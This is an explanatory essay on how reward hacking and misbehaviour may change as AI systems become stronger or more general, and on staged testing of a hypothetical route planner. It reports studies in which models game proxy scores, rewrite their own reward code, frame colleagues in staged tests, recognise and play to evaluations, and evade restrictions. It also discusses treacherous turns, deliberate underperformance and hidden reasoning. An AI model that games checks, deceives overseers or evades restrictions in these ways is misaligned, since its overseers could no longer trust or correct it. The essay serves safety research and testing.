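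In *On Google's Safety Plan*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, praised Google for stating its assumptions but called the assumption of roughly continuous progress "scary as all hell". He thought GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had already been relatively discontinuous jumps, at least from the outside, and he expected bigger ones once AI was improving AI. He also disputed that continuous capabilities would lead to continuous behaviour. New strategies become viable when a system passes some threshold, so its behaviour may change abruptly, and a gradually growing risk can suddenly cause harm.

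The horizon example supports Mowshowitz on this point. The planner's ability doesn't change between 14 days and 16, so even the most accurate forecast of its capabilities would miss the switch. Google DeepMind's evidence about what models can do is good, but it is much weaker evidence of what they will choose to do.

Kruel's question exposes another gap, because connecting a planner to a payment service takes almost no computing power, data or research but greatly increases what the planner can affect. An assumption about gradual increases in those inputs provides little reassurance about that kind of change. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* raises a related worry about techniques that get more out of an existing model. If someone outside the company discovers one that works on a model already in use, many people could suddenly gain abilities that nobody has tested for safety.

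Mowshowitz wanted Google DeepMind to have at least a basic plan for a sudden jump, though he didn't think it should plan mainly for one. He wanted firm commitments made in advance about who has to raise the alarm and what happens next, because there would be little time and a lot of pressure to carry on.

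## Experiments on stronger and more broadly trained systems

If forecasts of a system's abilities don't show how it will behave, researchers have to give systems a flawed score to optimise and watch what happens. In most experiments so far, researchers make a system stronger without giving it a new kind of task. In others, they train a language model to misbehave in one area and check whether it misbehaves elsewhere. Neither is the same as connecting a route planner to a booking service, so the results are only indirect evidence on Kruel's question.

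### Cars that learned not to merge

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents by reinforcement learning in four simulated settings. The agents drove cars in traffic, set social distancing rules during an epidemic, gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, or flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers defined the true reward as well as nine flawed proxies, so after training agents on the proxies they could calculate the true reward the agents earned.

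In the clearest case, an agent controls self-driving cars that have to join a busy motorway from a slip road. The other cars follow a standard model of human driving, going as fast as they can and slowing down when they get close to the car in front. The agent receives the position and speed of each car it controls and of the vehicles directly ahead and behind, and sets how hard its cars accelerate or brake. The designers want short journeys without too much acceleration, but the proxy uses average speed instead of journey time.

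Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. This raised the average speed, because the motorway cars greatly outnumbered the stopped ones and no longer had to brake for merging cars. It also raised the average journey time, because the stopped cars made no progress.

An example with invented numbers shows why stopping on the slip road can raise the average speed. Suppose there are 19 cars on the motorway and one on the slip road. If the car merges, all 20 travel at 90 kilometres an hour. If it stops, 19 travel at 100 and one at zero, for an average of 95. The plan resembles holding an ambulance at a red light, but a trained system actually found this one.

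Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the setting. At a certain size, the proxy reward abruptly rose and the true reward dropped. They call this a phase transition, and it fits the definition of a tipping point in the failure mode. But each result came from a separately trained network, so the experiment shows what networks of different sizes tend to learn, not how one network changes as it grows. The networks were also tiny by current standards. The one the researchers later used as an example of acceptable merging had a single hidden layer of four units.

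### Proxies that failed gradually or not at all

As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and it fell sharply for four of those. Three of the sharp falls were in traffic. They involved the average-speed proxy, one that penalised lane changes too lightly, and one that measured speed only near the merge. The fourth was in the epidemic simulation, where the proxy counted health and the economy but ignored political cost. Larger networks tightened restrictions before hospitals showed signs of trouble, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The paper counts this as a failure because people may resent strict rules when they can't see an emergency, though a health minister might consider the larger networks' policy a success.

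In the diabetes case, the outcome got worse as the networks grew, but without a sharp transition. The proxy was the patient's medical risk, and the true objective was the cost to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. The paper prices an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit would pay for about 4,200 units, but the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall. A patient with good insurance might prefer that treatment anyway, so whether this is a Goodhart failure depends on whose objective counts as the true one.

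In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, so they earned more of the game's real points. Some agents, however, found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it was safe.

The researchers also made agents stronger in other ways:

- Letting cars choose their acceleration more finely left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward.
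- More random testing for infection gave the epidemic agent better information, and the true reward fell slightly.
- Longer training in Riverraid, with too small a penalty for jerky flying, first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

The paper comes closest to widening an agent's scope with the finer acceleration, which adds options such as braking very gently, but the agent still only drives cars. The paper uses the word "scope" differently, for a category of errors in which the proxy measures too small an area, such as speed on highways but not on local streets.

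In most cases, these failures occurred even though the proxy had a strong positive correlation with the true objective across 30 simulated runs. The exception was average speed at the merge, the paper's most striking example. The correlation there was negative, so a fairly simple check might have exposed the proxy.

### Detectors with blind spots

Pan and colleagues then tested whether a program could detect the bad agents without access to the true reward. They gave each detector a trusted agent, whose results were acceptable but not the best possible, and a set of other agents to compare with it. The detectors measured how differently each agent acted from the trusted one at every moment, using one of two standard measures, Jensen–Shannon or Hellinger. They then took either the average or the range of those differences.

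The table gives the chance that a detector rated a randomly chosen problematic agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Average, Jensen–Shannon | Average, Hellinger | Range, Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed measured only near the ramp | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
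| Merge, average speed for journey time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one task. The detector that did best on the epidemic task did worst on speed near the ramp, so a developer who couldn't see the true reward wouldn't know which detector to trust. The percentages are rough, because each task had only 10 to 23 agents and one of the researchers labelled them by hand.

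Better detectors may exist, but this approach is inherently difficult because an agent that drives much better than the trusted one will also drive differently. If developers train an agent to satisfy the detector, the detector becomes another proxy, which is why Pan and colleagues say that it would have to withstand an agent optimising against it.

### Smooth curves in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a much smoother pattern. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against one of these proxies and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

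In the simplest method, best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. The gold score, measured from the original model's average, closely followed

R = d(α − βd)

for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d)

for reinforcement learning. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. A large α means that optimisation helps a lot at first, and a large β means that the benefit soon wears off.

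With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which takes about 150 answers. The score falls to 0.75 at 22,000 answers and returns to zero at about 24 million. The reinforcement learning score declines more slowly by this measure, returning to zero about 2.7 times as far from the original model as its peak, compared with twice as far for best-of-n.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. This is good evidence that no sudden drop lay just beyond the data. The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports a similarly close fit with a much larger gold model of 70 billion parameters. Its formula also accounts for how much preference data the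 proxy learned from, and it explains 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one didn't exploit the proxy more. It benefited less from optimisation, but the gold score peaked at nearly the same distance from the initial model for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Two sizes aren't many, but the result is evidence against a simple rule that larger models do more damage with the same proxy.

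The contrast with the merging cars may come partly from averaging. A gold score combines answers to many different prompts, so it could hide abrupt changes, as the average over ten cities did for the planner. In the merging case, one change of plan affects nearly everything the agent does. The gold score also comes from a model, so if that model and the proxy both overrate an answer, the experiment counts the answer as good.

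### When one trick leads to another

A system that learns to exploit one score might go on to exploit others. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained language-model assistants on a series of tasks that offered progressively more serious ways to cheat. Learning the easier tricks made the assistants more likely to use the later ones. Some assistants even rewrote the code that calculated their own reward, which they had never been trained to do. A route planner that edited its log of arrival times would be doing something similar.

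In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues put the rate of tampering at less than 1 per cent in tasks outside the training. Neither retraining the assistants not to cheat nor training them to be harmless eliminated it. If the rate were one in 200, a developer who ran 100 trials would have about a 61 per cent chance of seeing no tampering. Events this rare also can't show whether the tendency grew steadily or appeared at a threshold. The survey describes a "critical phase transition" after which models develop a general strategy for gaming their evaluators, but this is an interpretation, and the experiment didn't measure such a transition.

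*Countdown-Code* (2026) tracks both rewards during training. When cheating began, the true reward stopped rising in two models and fell in two others. The cheating carried over to coding problems that the models hadn't trained on. They cheated less often on the harder of two problem sets, perhaps because cheating successfully was harder there too.

*SimHack* (2026) found that how often a model cheats before training does not reliably predict the onset of hacking, defined as the first training step at which the hacking rate reaches a chosen level, such as 50 per cent. A model that hardly cheated at the start could find an exploit, adopt it quickly and reach that level much sooner than a model that had cheated more. The onset for the same starting model also varied widely with the training method.

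### Emergent misalignment

In a related experiment, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained (fine-tuned) language models on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Models fine-tuned on comparable control examples did not give such answers.

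Edward Turner and colleagues reported later in 2025 that the change was sudden. They fine-tuned only a very small add-on to the model, called an adapter, which made it easier to see what the training had altered. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) reports that Turner's team found the adapter learned a direction associated with misalignment, and did so within a narrow window of training steps, in models of several families and sizes.

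In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this by training an adapter for a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. At regular intervals they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another language model rate the answers. They also looked for sudden turns in the adapter's path through training. At each step they compared the direction back to its position five steps earlier with the direction forward to its position five steps later. These directions are opposite if the path is straight and the same if the adapter doubles back.

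The model became misaligned, giving more misaligned answers soon after the risky training began. The adapter's path turned sharply at about step 200, but this didn't coincide with the change in behaviour, and no similar turn appeared when Rao and colleagues later made the model safe and then risky again. This weakens the claim that a turn in the adapter's path marks the moment a model becomes misaligned. It doesn't refute Turner and colleagues in general, since Rao and colleagues used one model and mostly one dataset.

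Their attempt to reverse the misalignment is another reason for caution. At first, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to reverse it so thoroughly that more bad advice couldn't bring it back. But the good examples were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, bad advice did bring the misalignment back, so the seemingly deep change in the model had depended on the length of the answers.

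The way they counted misaligned answers could also exaggerate a jump. An answer counted only if the rating model gave it less than 30 out of 100 for alignment and more than 50 for coherence, so a drop in the alignment score from 32 to 28 is enough to change the count. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same problem in tests of arithmetic.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that some questions brought out much more misalignment than others, and that the model's internal activity before any fine-tuning could be used to partly predict which ones. If that holds more widely, developers may be able to get some warning of where the effects of bad training will spread, even if they can't predict when.

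### Anthropic's study and two attempts to repeat it

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the effect in a more realistic setting. They trained a model on coding tasks from Anthropic's own model training, which had flaws that let a model pass the tests without solving the problem. The model learned about the exploits beforehand, either from its instructions or from specially written documents. As it learned to reward hack, it also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety research, none of which the training had rewarded.

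In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They changed the tests for 103 coding problems so that correct solutions would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers. They measured misalignment with an automated audit and two staged situations. In one, the model learns that a trading firm will expand its use of AI if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it has a chance to frame someone.

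Misalignment rose as the model began to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to. The five hacking runs ended with misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined scale from 0 to 1, by which time the models were hacking nearly every time. The published curves climb together, but each training run lasted only 24 steps, and the hacking curves average several runs, which could again hide sudden switches.

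The spread also depended on how the researchers presented the hacking. When the training instructions said that hacking was acceptable, the model hacked just as readily but ended up about as well aligned as models that had never learned to hack. So the same exploit, with the same effect on the score, can affect behavior outside the task very differently. Jose and Stastny tried to prevent the spread in advance by training the model on about 56,000 documents that described hacking as harmless. The model came to speak well of hacking, even under hostile questioning, but its misalignment scores after training were worse, at 0.37 to 0.55. This suggests that a model's statements about hacking are a poor guide to how learning to hack will affect its other behavior.

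The UK AI Security Institute had less consistent results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. When the instructions described the exploits, all four learned to hack under most training settings. When the models had only read documents about the exploits, the two Olmo models learned to hack but the two GPT-OSS models didn't.

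Broader misalignment varied across models and tests. The highest overall score after training on documents, averaged over six tests, was 12.8 per cent, in the smallest model. Almost 11 of those points came from the trading-firm test, where the model framed a colleague 65 per cent of the time. A second run that differed only in its random starting point did so 39 per cent of the time. The larger, 32-billion-parameter Olmo model scored about 6 per cent overall. In one version of the experiment, the largest GPT-OSS model became less misaligned after training.

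These studies support the claim that reward hacking can lead to wider misbehaviour, but not that it usually does, or that stronger models are more prone to it. The models could already write code, hold conversations and send emails, and training changed how they used those abilities. A route planner without those abilities couldn't have framed anyone, even if it had learned to exploit its score.

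### Stronger models with smaller gaps

SpecBench, introduced in May 2026, suggests that strength can help. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. The researchers kept back a second set, which checked whether the features worked together, as the written instructions required. They define the reward-hacking gap as

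gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

If the program is a database, a visible test might check that it can join two tables, while a hidden test might require it to join them, group the results and filter the groups in one query. An agent that passes 98 per cent of the visible tests and 70 per cent of the hidden ones has a gap of 28 percentage points.

Nearly every agent did very well on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests differed more. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge exam had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores on average, though even the strongest had one. This trend across models showed no sudden change at a particular level of ability.

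The gap also tended to grow with the size of the task. For each tenfold increase in the amount of code required, the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points. The worst gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000, meaning a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. Code size predicts the gap only loosely, though (R² = 0.21). More time to search for a solution didn't reliably close the gap, and in some settings the worst cases became worse.

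A gap can come from gaming or from a lack of skill. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs, which is clearly reward hacking. But an agent that honestly tries to build a database and can't get its parts to work together will also have a gap. Stronger models may therefore have smaller gaps because they are better programmers, not because they are less inclined to cheat. The user gets a broken program either way, but the two explanations lead to different predictions about what a still stronger model would do.

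Other recent experiments give mixed results on whether stronger models hack more. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models that work with images and text hacked less, but a model with 32 billion parameters still hacked 11.9 per cent of the time with clean data and the better of two reward designs. By contrast, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that using reinforcement learning to train open models to reason increased their rate of gaming by 32 to 170 per cent in four comparisons. Letting models reason for longer also raised the rate a little, though not in every test.

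*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a threshold in model size. After training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters hacked 8 per cent of the time, while three models with 7 or 8 billion did so 45 to 50 per cent of the time. The larger models were also much better at predicting what the evaluator would accept. With only two sizes to compare, the increase could be steep but gradual as easily as sudden, so "threshold" is a little strong.

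These results may be consistent with each other. A very weak model can't work out how to cheat. A somewhat stronger one can, but may still find the honest solution too difficult. A model that can easily do the work has less to gain from cheating. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most models cheated more as the researchers made puzzles harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in the word game Wordle. If this explanation is right, a developer who sees cheating decline as models improve should check whether it returns when tasks get harder, as they tend to when a system is connected to new tools.

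### How far to trust the evidence

In a review published in October 2026, Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies of behaviour that might lead to a loss of human control over AI. Three of the researchers independently assessed whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered all of that behaviour, and whether its results would carry over to the real world. They concluded that the evidence made reward hacking a "weakly plausible" contributor to loss of control. This rating reflects the quality of the evidence and does not mean that the danger is small.

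Their rating for reward hacking rests on only two studies. They thought the experiment by Denison and colleagues needed caution on all three counts because its tasks were artificial and tampering was so rare. The other study, by Bondarenko and colleagues in 2025, found that reasoning models gamed their instructions. It was better at measuring what it claimed to measure, but its prompts may have encouraged the result. The review also covers Betley and colleagues' work on insecure code and questions whether the models had learned a wrong goal or were just behaving inconsistently.

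None of the 19 studies received the top rating for how well its results apply to the real world. Uuk and colleagues doubt that a study of the most dangerous behaviour ever could, since no responsible researcher would let a model cause a real disaster to see whether it can. They chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, yet the evidence was still weak.

They stopped collecting studies in August 2025, so they didn't rate Anthropic's study, SpecBench or any of the 2026 experiments. These have different weaknesses when judged by the same three questions. Anthropic's tasks are more realistic than Denison's because they came from real training, but the researchers had told the model about the exploits. SpecBench's tasks are realistic, but it can't always distinguish cheating from incompetence. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, the true reward is defined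 exactly, but the world is highly simplified.

### Strength, training and scope

The table sorts the main experiments by what the researchers changed.

| Experiment | What changed | Measure of the true objective or of misbehaviour | Sharp or gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Strength: network size, training time, finer actions, better observations | A true reward the researchers defined | Sharp for four of nine proxies as size grew |
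| Gao and colleagues | Strength: amount of optimisation, sizes of proxy and language model | A larger "gold" reward model | Gradual rise, then gradual fall |
| Denison and colleagues | Training: a series of exploitable tasks | Whether the model rewrote its own reward | Too rare to tell |
| Rao and colleagues | Training: risky or safe financial advice | Ratings of answers to harmless questions | Quick change in behaviour, with no matching internal jump |
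| Jose and Stastny, after Anthropic | Training: coding tasks with exploits | An audit and two staged situations | Rose together with hacking, over very few steps |
| Zhao and colleagues | Strength: the model and its search; also task size | Hidden tests | Gradual, with wide variation |

None of these experiments varies scope in the sense of the seven steps. The studies of training come closest, because they test whether behaviour learned on one kind of task appears in another, but the model could already do both kinds before the experiment began. The jobs in SpecBench are all programming, and making them larger is more like lengthening a planner's horizon than giving it new powers.

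Searches have found no experiment that turns one narrow system into a general agent and measures the true objective at each step. Such a study would have to keep the planner's score fixed while adding tools. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether a failure came from a new tool or a change in the score. The study would also need a true objective that still made sense once the planner was booking restaurants, and such an objective is much harder to define than average journey time.

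The nearest evidence is *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their makers, 16 of them newly documented and told by the researchers involved. Some concern narrow systems that learned to play a game, while others concern general models trained on text from the internet. Dharna and colleagues conclude that the old ways of exploiting a score persist in general models and can become worse there. The accounts show that similar failures occur in both narrow and general systems. But they involve different systems with different scores, and people remember the surprising cases, so they can't show how often such failures happen or at what point between narrow and general they become more serious.

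## Testing a system while it is being made more general

Developers have no experiment to guide them, so they have to find out where a narrow system becomes dangerous as they extend it. They can test the system after each change and continue only if it passes, but a planner that passes at one step can still fail at the next. The next change may give it actions or put it in situations that the old tests didn't cover. It may also remove whatever had been making the planner behave well, such as its inability to get away with misbehaving.

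### What 3,000 clean tests rule out

Suppose developers run a planner on 3,000 journeys, picked at random from ordinary use, and see no serious failure. If the planner fails on each journey with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^3,000. That chance is 5 per cent when

(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/3,000 = 1/1,000.

If a planner passes 3,000 tests without a failure, statisticians put the upper limit on its failure rate at 1 in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence. A planner with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing every test. The limit is about 3 divided by the number of tests, where 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but these tests can't show that. At a million uses a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means 1,000 failures a day. Developers who wanted the same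 confidence in a limit of one failure a day would need about three million tests without a failure.

The limit is weaker if the tests resemble each other. If developers wrote 100 scenarios and reworded each one 30 times, and the planner always treats the 30 versions of a scenario alike, the developers have in effect run only 100 tests. The upper limit is then about 3 per cent, or 30,000 failures a day.

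What counts as one test also matters. An agent at step 6 might take 500 actions to complete a single request. If developers have shown only that it goes wrong in at most 1 action in 1,000, and the errors are independent, it could go wrong at least once in 39 per cent of such requests.

Even a good limit applies only to situations like those in the tests. *Context disaster*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, illustrates this with two barrels: random draws from one support a statistical guarantee about later draws from that barrel, but not about draws from the other. Suppose that developers run their 3,000 tests and then add a booking tool, which the system uses one time in a thousand. Every one of those uses could fail without contradicting the test results, which would add another 1,000 failures a day. Running more of the old tests would not rule these failures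 out.

### Context disasters

The entry describes Yudkowsky's idea of a context disaster, in which a system behaves well while it is weak but doesn't produce good outcomes once it is smarter or has more options. In one example, programmers give an AI the goal of producing smiles. During development, its best method is to make people happy, and the tests keep going well. Later it invents molecular nanotechnology and can produce far more smiles by making tiny smiley faces out of molecules, which would leave no room for people.

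The same idea fits the notation for the route planner. Let G measure the true objective, with zero for the outcome if nobody runs the system at all. Let a₁ be the plan with the highest expected proxy score among those the system can find during testing, and a₂ the best-scoring plan among the larger set it can find later. A context disaster occurs when

E[G(a₁)] > 0 but E[G(a₂)] < 0.

The system chooses plans by the same rule in both settings, so the rule can pass a test in the first and still lead to disaster in the second.

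Fixing each bad plan as it turns up may not prevent this. Suppose testers catch the planner reserving three parking spaces for one driver and forbid duplicate bookings. If the planner later gains access to family accounts, it might reserve one space in each family member's name, because holding extra spaces would still raise its score.

To distrust a test, we need a specific reason to think that the new setting differs in a way that matters. The difference matters if the system gains a tool that adds high-scoring plans, but not if the map only gets a new colour scheme. It is not enough that the test came before the use it is meant to predict, since that is true of every test. Physicists measured the mass of the electron before 2017, and nobody worried that it would differ afterwards. The entry accepts this, and also that we can learn something about one barrel by testing a similar one.

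The argument is strongest in the case the entry addresses, where developers test a system once and then let it become much more powerful. Developers who extend a planner in small steps can test it again in each new setting. This retesting is inadequate only if the first failure in a new setting does irreversible harm, or if the system has learned to pass the tests.

### Treacherous turns

Bostrom described that last possibility in *Superintelligence*. A weak AI cooperates with people, and does so better as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it stops cooperating without warning and pursues its own goals. *Treacherous Turn*, another Alignment Forum entry, gives some reasons why this could benefit the AI. An agent that can't take what it wants by force does better by trading with others, and one that can't resist shutdown has reason to seem friendly.

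A treacherous turn is a context disaster in which the system predicts that its present course will lead to a result its operators would hate, while they expect a good result. The system in the reward-button example needn't have been treacherous in this sense, because it might not have considered seizing the button until an attempt was likely to succeed.

In 2014, the legal scholar John Danaher reconstructed Bostrom's case for doom on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions. He thought the "safety test objection" was forceful. According to this objection, if people test an AI rigorously in a constrained environment before releasing it, they should be able to make sure it is friendly. Bostrom's answer is the treacherous turn, which troubled Danaher because it seemed to imply that no amount of evidence could ever rule out the danger. In a later paper, Danaher compared it to sceptical theism, which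 holds that terrible suffering doesn't count against the existence of God, because God may have good reasons that humans can't see. Similarly, if an AI's good behaviour may always conceal bad intentions, it doesn't count in the AI's favour.

In a reply that *Context disaster* quotes, Yudkowsky imagines that somebody is due to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a transaction that a con man could use to steal ten billion from you. Asking them for five-dollar bills on Tuesday wouldn't show that they are honest, because a con man would hand the bills over as readily as an altruist would.

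How much developers can learn from clean tests depends on how well a system can deceive them. Suppose, for illustration, that they think there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is only pretending to share their aims. If it would pretend perfectly, ten clean tests leave that estimate at 10 per cent. But if a pretender had a 10 per cent chance of slipping up in each test, it would have only a 35 per cent chance of passing all ten, and ten clean tests would lower the estimate to just under 4 per cent. Danaher's worry therefore applies in full only to a perfect deceiver. Tests of outward behaviour are most useful while a system is still bad at hiding things, which is a reason to start them early in the series.

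Yudkowsky suggested looking for evidence elsewhere, for example by logging a system's thoughts to catch its first intention to hide them. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers something to log, but developers can easily make this log unreliable. If a penalty for taking shortcuts also applies to the model's written reasoning, the model may learn to stop mentioning its shortcuts while still taking them. Anyone who judged the training by that reasoning would then overestimate its success.

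### Models that recognise a test

Tests often look artificial, and a model may have learned to answer more carefully when a situation resembles one. It can therefore behave differently in a test without having a secret long-term plan. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks, Anthropic acknowledges that it can't guarantee it will keep meeting its own safety criteria, because AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

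Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well when it does. If it passes 3,000 tests, only 300 of them show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, so the upper limit on its failure rate in those cases is about 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. The developers probably don't know this, because they can't tell which tests it recognised.

One remedy is to make tests more like ordinary use. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which predicts how a model will behave after launch. According to a summary by AI Brief (2026), OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations with identifying details removed, and its predictions were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the method predicts that a model will misbehave 10 times in 100,000 conversations, the true figure will be between about 7 and 15 roughly half the time. Models were also less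 likely to recognise that they were being tested. OpenAI extended the method to coding agents by simulating the tools they use.

This looks like an improvement for a new model that does roughly the same job as the old one, but it should help less when developers widen a system's scope. For example, before a map company launches a booking tool in its planner, it has millions of records of people asking for directions but none of people using the planner to book things.

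### A testing sequence for the route planner

A company that wants to take its planner from step 4 to step 7 could reasonably follow six rules, though each has a drawback.

The company should change one property at a time. Step 5, as described earlier, lets the planner book, pay, drive and set traffic signals all at once, and if complaints doubled afterwards, nobody would know which power caused the increase. Adding the powers separately is slow. Ten changes with two weeks of testing each take 20 weeks, while a competitor that tests them all together takes two. Testing each new power by itself also isn't enough, since two properties that are harmless separately may do harm together. For example, a planner that counts results weeks ahead and can make purchases might gain by signing users up for a year's parking that they can manage only through the app. It would have no reason to do this if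 it counted only today's trip, and no way to do it if it couldn't act. So at each change, developers have to test all the properties the planner has accumulated, including the ways its tools might interact.

They should also retest before each change, and not assume that the last set of tests still fits. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get round it. The company's existing tests had missed this behaviour. OpenAI noticed it during limited use by its own staff, paused access, and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and built a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions, because each action could look acceptable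 by itself. When OpenAI replayed some of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor.

That is close to what the company with the route planner ought to do when it lengthens the horizon, but it also shows a weakness of the rule, because the new tests came from failures that had already happened. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's openness but warned that developers who keep patching the latest symptom without finding the underlying problem are sitting on a "time bomb". A system can also improve on a test without improving in general. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models directly on cases like those in one of their tests. Scores on that test rose, but separate audits showed no such improvement. Training a model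 to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked much better, cutting the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. So some good behaviour carries over to new settings, but developers can find out which only if they keep some tests out of training, because they can no longer judge the planner by a test they have used to fix it.

The third rule is to measure the true objective separately from the proxy. At step 4 the planner's score is its users' ratings, so the company would need to ask other people, such as residents and drivers who use another app, and check a sample of journeys by hand. If a careful judgment of one journey costs £5, each run of the 3,000 tests costs £15,000. By step 6 deciding what to measure is a bigger problem than the money, since people judging an agent's plan for an unfamiliar task may not notice its flaws. If developers start choosing versions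 by this second measure, it becomes a proxy too, as Pan and colleagues warned about their detectors.

Tests of behaviour can't distinguish a planner that won't do something harmful from one that can't yet, so developers should also test what the planner is able to do. They could tell it to get the highest score by any means in a simulated city, and see whether it finds the trick with the spare parking spaces. If it finds the trick when asked but never uses it otherwise, its good behaviour is more informative than that of a planner that couldn't have found it. But ability tests are easy to do badly. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its ability tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, and could therefore have underestimated what the models could do. A system might also deliberately underperform. Ability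 tests will sometimes raise false alarms too, because a system may have a harmful ability that it never chooses to use.

Near a suspected threshold, the steps should be smaller. Developers can decide where to slow down with a simple formula:

alarm level = threshold − largest gain from one change − measurement error.

In the reward-button example, the system starts to prefer seizing the button when its chance of success passes 0.9. The chance rises from 0.2 to 0.5 between the first two versions, a gain of 0.3. If developers can measure the chance to within 0.05, they should slow down when it reaches 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.55. The third version, at 0.85, passes this limit one change before the system's preference switches. If the third version had reached 0.95, developers would have passed the threshold without warning. The formula works only if the next gain is not much bigger than the last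 and developers know where the threshold is. Smaller steps won't smooth out a sudden switch like the one in the horizon example, but they do show where it happens.

The last rule is to keep each change reversible. A company can give a new tool to 1 per cent of its users, cap what the planner may spend and keep the old version ready. If a tool used a million times a day would fail 1,000 times, a trial on 1 per cent of users cuts that to ten. The trial also takes longer to reveal rare failures. A failure that happens once in a million uses would occur about once a day in full use, but only once every 100 days in the trial.

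Restoring the old code also doesn't undo what the system has already done. During OpenAI's internal trial, the long-running model had instructions to report its results only on the company's internal chat, but it also posted them on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but several people had already read it, and they later used the method in record-setting entries to a public competition. The post did little harm because it only spread a good idea about training small models, but a private medical record would have been just as hard to recall.

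Applied to the planner, the rules give a sequence like this one.

| Change | What stays the same | What to test first | What developers can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon longer by a day | Score and tools | How close harmful plans come to the best score | The horizon, though not the loss of users who have left |
| Free bookings | Score and horizon | Whether other drivers can still park | Bookings, until the time arrives |
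| Payments up to £5 | Score, horizon and booking rules | Whether users wanted what it bought | Most payments, through refunds |
| Signals at one junction | Everything else | Everyone's waiting time, first in simulation | The signal timing, though not a delay to an ambulance |
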